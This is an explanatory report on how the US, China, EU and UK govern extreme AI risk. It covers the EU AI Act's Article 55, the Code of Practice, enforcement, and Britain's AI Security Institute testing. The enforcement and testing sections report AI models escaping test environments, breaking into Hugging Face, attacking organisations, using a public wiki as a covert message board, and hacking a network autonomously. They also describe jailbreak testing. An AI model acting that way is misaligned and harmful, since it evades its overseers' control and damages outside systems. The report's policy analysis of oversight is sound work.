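# How the United States, China and Europe govern extreme AI risk, and whether they are converging

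## What extreme AI risk means, who governs it, and how agreement can be measured

Extreme AI risk is the risk that an advanced AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems, or a lasting loss of human control. It became a subject of diplomacy in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the United Kingdom. Since then, the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom have each built their own systems for governing it. Officials in all four places now describe the risk in much the same words. It is harder to tell whether they are responding in the same way, because "agreement" between governments can mean anything from a shared phrase to a treaty with inspectors.

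### What makes a risk extreme

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities warned that general-purpose AI might soon acquire dangerous abilities, such as offensive hacking or strong manipulation. They wanted developers to test whether a model could do serious harm and whether it was inclined to do so. Governments have since settled on a fairly stable list of concerns: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control.

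An AI model might help an untrained person make a weapon by talking them through steps that used to need an expert. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule this out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that these models now beat PhD-level experts at planning laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Nobody knows how far the remaining obstacles, such as getting hold of the materials, would stop an attacker.

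Cyberattacks are the best documented of the three. In 2023, the models AISI tested could manage the tasks of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, the models it tested could complete some tasks that normally require ten years' experience. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in ordinary intrusions. The extreme case is an attack that brings down a power grid or a payment system. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

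Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control, and concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for that. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November report with two co-leads from Beijing and one from Cambridge, points to newer evidence from cases in which models under test affected real systems outside the test environment. At OpenAI, a model got around its controls, while at Anthropic, staff had misconfigured the test environment. Both cases fall well short of the February report's definition of loss of control.

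Everyday harms such as biased decisions, false content, fraud and breaches of privacy or copyright already affect large numbers of people, usually one case at a time, and courts or regulators can often remedy a single case. The World Internet Conference ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems now, and says the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from model tests and expert judgment. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among China specialists in June 2026, describes a pyramid with frontier risks at the tip, questions of data, copyright and liability in the middle, and effects on jobs, mental health and inequality at the base. The contributor suspects that the base may matter most in the long run.

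The line between everyday AI harms and extreme risks is blurry, since a skill used to write scams may later help someone hack a hospital. We still need to draw it before comparing countries, because a government can have many AI laws but few that address extreme risk. China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-made content, for instance, are binding and detailed, but they address an everyday harm.

### Four terms that the rules depend on

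A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. The World Internet Conference therefore defines the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power.

Legislators usually want a numerical threshold, and they most often base it on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and both the EU and some American states set legal thresholds at around that order of magnitude. The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it in advance, but it is only a rough indicator of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3, a model the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025, took about one seventieth of the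 compute used for xAI's Grok 3, released earlier that year, yet Qwen3 scored higher on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks (145 against 139).

In a *safety framework*, an AI developer describes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks use if-then rules. For example, if a model can give real help with a biological weapon, the company adds certain protections before release. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, nearly all voluntarily.

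An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Small firms and researchers benefit a lot from this. But the developer cannot recall the model, users can remove its safeguards fairly easily, and no company monitors what they do with it. Rules that rely on the developer to monitor users therefore have little effect on open-weight models.

### Who holds power

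In the United States, the president, Congress and the states compete to govern AI. The president directs federal agencies by executive order, Congress passes statutes, and each state can pass its own laws unless federal law overrides them, which is called preemption. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by April 2026, as Xiaotong Sun notes in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, while nearly 40 states had pursued AI bills in 2025 alone. The White House wants preemption, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles the technical work, including testing models.

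In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction and state bodies write the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China usually leads. It is both a Party office and a state regulator, so politics and administration are mostly not separate. It seldom acts alone. Seven departments jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, and ten issued the April 2026 guideline on ethics reviews. The ministries for industry and for public security are regular partners. The national legislature acts later and less often. AI first entered a national law through an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026.

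In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Commission also enforces the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, so the quality of supervision depends partly on the administrations of the 27 member states.

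Britain makes its own policy. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its influence comes from its technical skill and the access companies grant it.

### Who builds the models, and how far behind the others are

American companies build the most capable models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch lists models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

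Most measurements from 2026 put the leading Chinese models about four to eight months behind the American ones. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American leaders. In July, it rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds a slightly smaller lag in hacking ability, at four to seven months for the same two Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that export controls will push the gap to as much as nine months.

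Other reports suggest the two countries are almost level. Caixin Global (2026) cited a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. The two figures can hardly use the same measure, since the April figure was already lower. A gap of a few percent is compatible with a gap of months, because test scores bunch together near the top and a few points can stand for half a year of work. An average can also hide a wide gap on the tasks that matter most for extreme risk. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5.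 Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

European developers are further behind. In Epoch AI's data, Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 135 in May 2025, when OpenAI's best model scored 147. An American model had already scored about 135 in October 2024.

This pattern shapes what each government can do. The United States can regulate most of the frontier companies under its own law. The EU mostly regulates foreign firms, and can do so because they want to sell in Europe. China governs developers that are some months behind but mostly publish their model weights, as described in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model may therefore appear within a year in a model that anyone can download.

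### Four levels of agreement

It helps to sort agreement between governments into four levels, and older fields than AI supply clear examples.

The lowest level of agreement is shared language. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers, including China, repeated the sentence in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russian leaders soon hinted at using nuclear weapons.

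The next form of agreement is similar instruments, meaning the same kind of legal tool. The EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, and China's 2021 personal information law are similar on paper. Both let people see and delete data about themselves, and both allow fines based on a company's turnover, up to 4 percent in the EU and 5 percent in China.

Similar enforcement means that authorities apply their tools to similar cases with similar results. Aviation comes close, because nearly all countries work from common safety standards. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. American regulators cleared the plane in November 2020 and European regulators in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on it again until January 2023.

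The highest level of agreement is a commitment between countries that each side can check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a more modest example. Operators at both ends send test messages around the clock, so each side knows that the other is keeping the line open.

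Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the next, because each level requires something the one below did not. Diplomats can produce a joint statement on their own, but a law requires a domestic majority, or at least a leadership that wants the law. Enforcement requires money, skilled staff and access to the companies, and a checkable commitment requires a government to let a rival see things it would rather hide. A similar drop appears even within single countries. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most fairly well prepared in institutions, but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Because the assessment relied on what governments have published, actual practice may well be worse.

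The levels also need not be reached in order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because both feared an accidental war, even though their domestic laws had almost nothing in common. A commitment can also fail when it is needed. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but the Pentagon said Beijing declined its call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

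Governments can adopt the same rule for different reasons, which makes agreement harder to measure. The University of Turku overview starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's description of the American approach to technology as market-driven, the European one as rights-oriented and the Chinese one as state-led. Another scholar, Wenlong Li, fairly objects that such labels hide disagreements within each system and the gap between legal texts and enforcement. The labels still help in interpreting a rule that appears in all three places, such as a duty to test a model before release. Brussels might adopt it to protect people's safety and rights across a single market, Beijing to keep political control over information as well as to prevent disasters, and Washington to keep a cyberweapon away from its adversaries. Even if the three texts were nearly identical, the testers would look for different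 things, and each government would have its own reasons for dropping the rule. Brussels might yield to a lobby that finds testing too expensive, Beijing might drop the rule if the Party's priorities changed, and Washington might fear that testing was slowing American companies down while Chinese ones caught up.

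## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The EU governs extreme AI risk through a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that offers AI in the single market, wherever it is based. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT showed how many uses one model can have. A handful of articles in that chapter cover the most capable models. No US state law covers as many models or as broad a range of dangers as the Act does, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

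### How a model comes under the rules

The chapter sets two levels of rules. The lower level applies to all general-purpose models, which the Commission defines as models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

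The upper level is for models with *systemic risk*. This is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish in advance, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

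An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would need about a month to reach the threshold. At two dollars per chip-hour, this would cost roughly 14 million dollars, a small sum for a leading AI company. OpenAI had already crossed the threshold with GPT-4. California's frontier law sets its compute threshold ten times higher.

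A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It looks at the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

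This second route matters because developers have learned to build capable models with less compute. Alibaba's Qwen3, which scored higher than Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index, has 22 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens (small chunks of text). The usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, so a rule based on compute alone would have covered Grok 3 but not Qwen3.

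Providers that publish a model's weights still have these duties. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but only if their model does not carry systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers a sufficiently capable open-weight model in Europe therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI. These duties are harder to enforce for open-weight models, because an order to withdraw a model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

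### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". And they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

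The law states each duty in only a sentence or two, so a company may not know how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the University of Turku overview, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the drafting groups, which helps explain why the Code and the report describe the risks in similar terms.

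Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act until formal European standards replace it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In guidelines accompanying the Code, the Commission warned that such companies might receive more requests for information. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

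### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk, and it covers them from training through release and afterwards.

The company first writes a safety framework. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework at least once a year.

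It then identifies the risks of the particular model. Every signatory must assess four of them:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm*: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident, or makes the result much worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
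- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Governments elsewhere share three of these concerns. Manipulation is more of a European addition, as CSIS observes in its comparison with American bills. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and develop scenarios for how each harm might occur.

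The central step is to set *risk tiers* in advance, which are measurable levels of danger defined mainly by what the model can do. For biological weapons, a company might put textbook knowledge in the lowest tier, real help to a novice in a laboratory in the next, and help to an expert designing a new pathogen in the highest. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached, so that the company decides how it would respond before it has a finished product to sell. The company then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

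This approach is weak because each company defines its own tiers. Two signatories can put the same ability in different tiers and both comply with the Code. The AI Office can compare the frameworks and object, but the Code sets no common standard for how much risk is too much.

Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, which, as CSIS points out, the Act itself does not require. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the Code, or if it searched for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception may matter a good deal for biological risks, where few people have both the expertise and permission to work with the relevant information.

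The security rules mainly protect the weights, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring. Each signatory must state which attackers it is protecting against, including at least its own insiders and criminals and other non-state groups. The rules stop applying to a model once the company publishes its weights, and they do not cover a model that is less capable than some open-weight model already available. Because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a company's older models can fall outside the security rules fairly quickly.

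Before release, the company sends the AI Office a *model report*. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and complete it up to 15 business days later. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The Office does not license models, so a company can launch without its approval.

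After release, the company has to watch for incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
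| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Infrastructure comes before deaths in this list, probably because a failing power grid can get worse while the authorities wait. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Who signed

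Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. This makes little difference for extreme risk, because the chapter xAI signed is the one that covers it.

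Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Some of the Code's detail does go beyond the wording of the Act, such as the provisions on outside evaluators. But a company that rejects the Code still has to comply with Article 55, and Meta has to show how it does so. No Chinese developer appeared on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

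### Powers and fines

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but these are no longer frontier models. In practice the Office starts with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as the first tool of choice and says there will be more of them.

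If talks fail, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the company has to provide access. Article 93 lets it order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before such an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

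Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The AI Act's higher maximum of 7 percent or €35 million, which news reports and law firms often quote, applies to banned practices such as social scoring, not to a developer's neglect of its duties under Article 55. The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even before proving any safety failure.

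### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. One set of questions covered safety and security, another covered copyright and transparency, and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Cornelißen notes that most were companies with which it had no informal dialogue yet, so the requests were largely a way to make contact with them.

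The harder cases involved companies that the Office already knew well. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on time. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the matter weeks before the public did.

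On 11 September Regnier said that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for formal answers because the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

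On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any fine is probably a long way off. Under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to go from opening a case against the platform X to issuing a first fine.

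A case against the two companies would depend on whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and legal experts doubt that the Commission can punish the companies for them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission might get around the exemption if the incidents show that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this reading because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as its use. Testing in real-world conditions also falls outside the exemption, but the legislators had planned trials in mind, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

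The Commission's argument is stronger if the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe than if they were purely experimental. The exemption's scope matters because a model that evades human control may well do so first in its developer's own tests. If the exemption covers those tests completely, the EU's rules on loss of control apply only after testing, when the most dangerous period may already be over.

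### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While the AI Office was preparing for enforcement, the EU was loosening other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The changes to the AI Act became law in the summer of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The changes also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

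The Omnibus did not change the duties in Article 55 or the date on which the Commission could begin to enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, reached the same conclusion about the powers in Articles 91 to 93. The Omnibus is therefore evidence that Europe is retreating from regulating everyday uses of AI, but not frontier models.

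For frontier companies, the main effect was that the AI Office now also supervises AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. This lets a single office follow a risk from the model into the product, but also increases its workload.

### Does the law burden a region with few frontier developers?

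Critics say Europe is regulating an industry it barely has. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They feared that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back in the AI race. It is reasonable to worry that the rules will burden newcomers most, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs evaluators, secure systems and lawyers whether it has ten million users or a billion. These costs would be a much heavier burden for a European start-up that spends 14 million dollars on a training run than they are for Google.

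For now, though, the systemic-risk rules fall mostly on American companies, because hardly anyone in Europe trains models at that level. The thousands of European firms that build products on other companies' models have no duties under Article 55. Mistral, the European developer with the most at stake, signed the full Code the same month it asked for the pause. Leading developers were already doing much of what the Code requires, such as maintaining a safety framework and testing for dangerous capabilities.

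Some supporters of the law go further and say it helps European business. Three AI safety campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this claim in an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises. The claim has some merit, because a bank or hospital that depends on an American model benefits if someone has checked that model. But these groups wanted strict enforcement regardless of its effect on business, and the benefit is much harder to measure than the cost of compliance.

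The criticism therefore applies better to the high-risk rules, which cover ordinary European firms and which the Omnibus has now delayed. It would apply more strongly to frontier models if a European developer came close to the lead. A more immediate drawback is that American companies might release models in Europe later, or not at all.

### Can the AI Office enforce it?

The Office is small. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. That is about one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people just to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

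Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed for early use of the new powers, concludes that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right, and it makes the numbers look less hopeless, because only a handful of companies are at the frontier. The Office can also use outside expertise. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how it appoints independent experts and gets technical access to a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI since September.

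More staff alone would not solve the problem of access, because the Office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. A developer counts its own training compute, runs most of its own tests and decides when something counts as a reportable incident. The November letter calls for the EU to be able to check such claims independently, including those about compute and test results. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

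Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, and the Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation. But the Commission has no standing presence in the laboratories, so it may not know when there is something to inspect. It runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source on what goes on inside a company.

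Political pressure may limit the AI Office as much as its headcount does. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the companies the AI Office would want to investigate first are American, so the Commission would have to defend a fine under Article 101 in a trade dispute with Washington as well as in court.

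## Britain's AI Security Institute and testing by agreement

Britain has no equivalent of Article 55. No British law requires a developer to test a frontier model, report an incident or show the model to an official before release. The government relies instead on AISI, whose staff test the models that companies agree to share. Britain has plenty of technical skill but cannot compel companies to cooperate, which is almost the reverse of the EU's problem.

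### Origins, name and money

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team with the Home Office began to study criminal misuse. The change made little difference to the work on extreme risk, since the institute was already testing for risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control. It did bring British vocabulary closer to that of the Trump administration, which dropped "safety" from the name of its own testing centre, now CAISI, four months later.

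In 2025 AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many as the EU's AI Office later had for AI safety. The latest British Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement did not break down the sum, so AISI's share could be small.

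The institute's place in government is less settled than its funding. Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the technology department that AISI belonged to. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). In December AISI's website still named the old department as its parent.

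### How a model reaches the testers

AISI has to negotiate access with each company. Several leading developers agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let the institute do so. Testing before release became normal only later. The government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding.

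A cooperative company can give the institute more access than an ordinary customer gets. For its latest hacking tests, AISI used versions of OpenAI's models with the cyber safeguards switched off. Testing this way shows what a model could do for someone who had got around the safeguards or stolen the weights, while testing with the safeguards on shows how well they work.

The government's *AI Security Institute* factsheet (2025) lists the main areas of testing as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. Cyber testers give models individual hacking tasks or place them in a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practice attacks. Autonomy tests check for skills that a model would need to escape human control. To test safeguards, staff search for a *universal jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden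 request.

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its test results mainly inside government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A company can then fix the problem before release, but it can also ignore the results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing. The institute has published more since its first trends report came out in December 2025. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which evaluators in the United States and elsewhere use.

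### What the tests have found

The 2025 report covered more than 30 models. Their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to dig.watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025).

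Safeguards improved too, and testers who had once found universal jailbreaks in minutes now needed several hours. The government's announcement of the report stressed this improvement, while BABL AI said safeguards lagged behind the risks. Both descriptions are fair, because several hours of skilled work will deter a casual user but is a small obstacle for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

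In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The designers had not planted a way in, and they had put the network through a security review, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

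Some of the conditions favoured the model. Its cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into, but at $50 an attempt, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of companies and fail at most of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

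The institute has also begun to give broader warnings. On 30 November it published a letter to Burnham from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They thought AI capabilities could exceed people's ability to oversee and control them, but were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This is expert judgment rather than a test result, but few officials anywhere have examined as many frontier models.

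### The international network

Other governments have copied the British model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members' powers differ a good deal. The AI Office, which represents the EU, can fine companies, while AISI can only advise them.

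The members have run joint tests, mainly to find out whether they measure the same thing. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. The second tested whether safeguards held up in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents; Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The testers learned that small choices in test setup could change the result. This matters because one government can hardly act on another's warning if the two would have scored the same model differently.

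In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British, American and international bodies had now all dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since its members compare methods and have no duty to share unreleased models or act on each other's findings.

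China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not a founding member of the network, and it still had not joined when the network changed its name. Its counterpart to AISI, CnAISDA, dates from 2025. AISI can still test most leading Chinese models without permission because their weights are public, but it usually has to wait until they are released. It can warn about problems in an American model before release, but only if the company gives it access.

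### Seventeen days without early access

That access stopped in September 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

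The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. This was a change for the British, because AISI had typically tested models before their public release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

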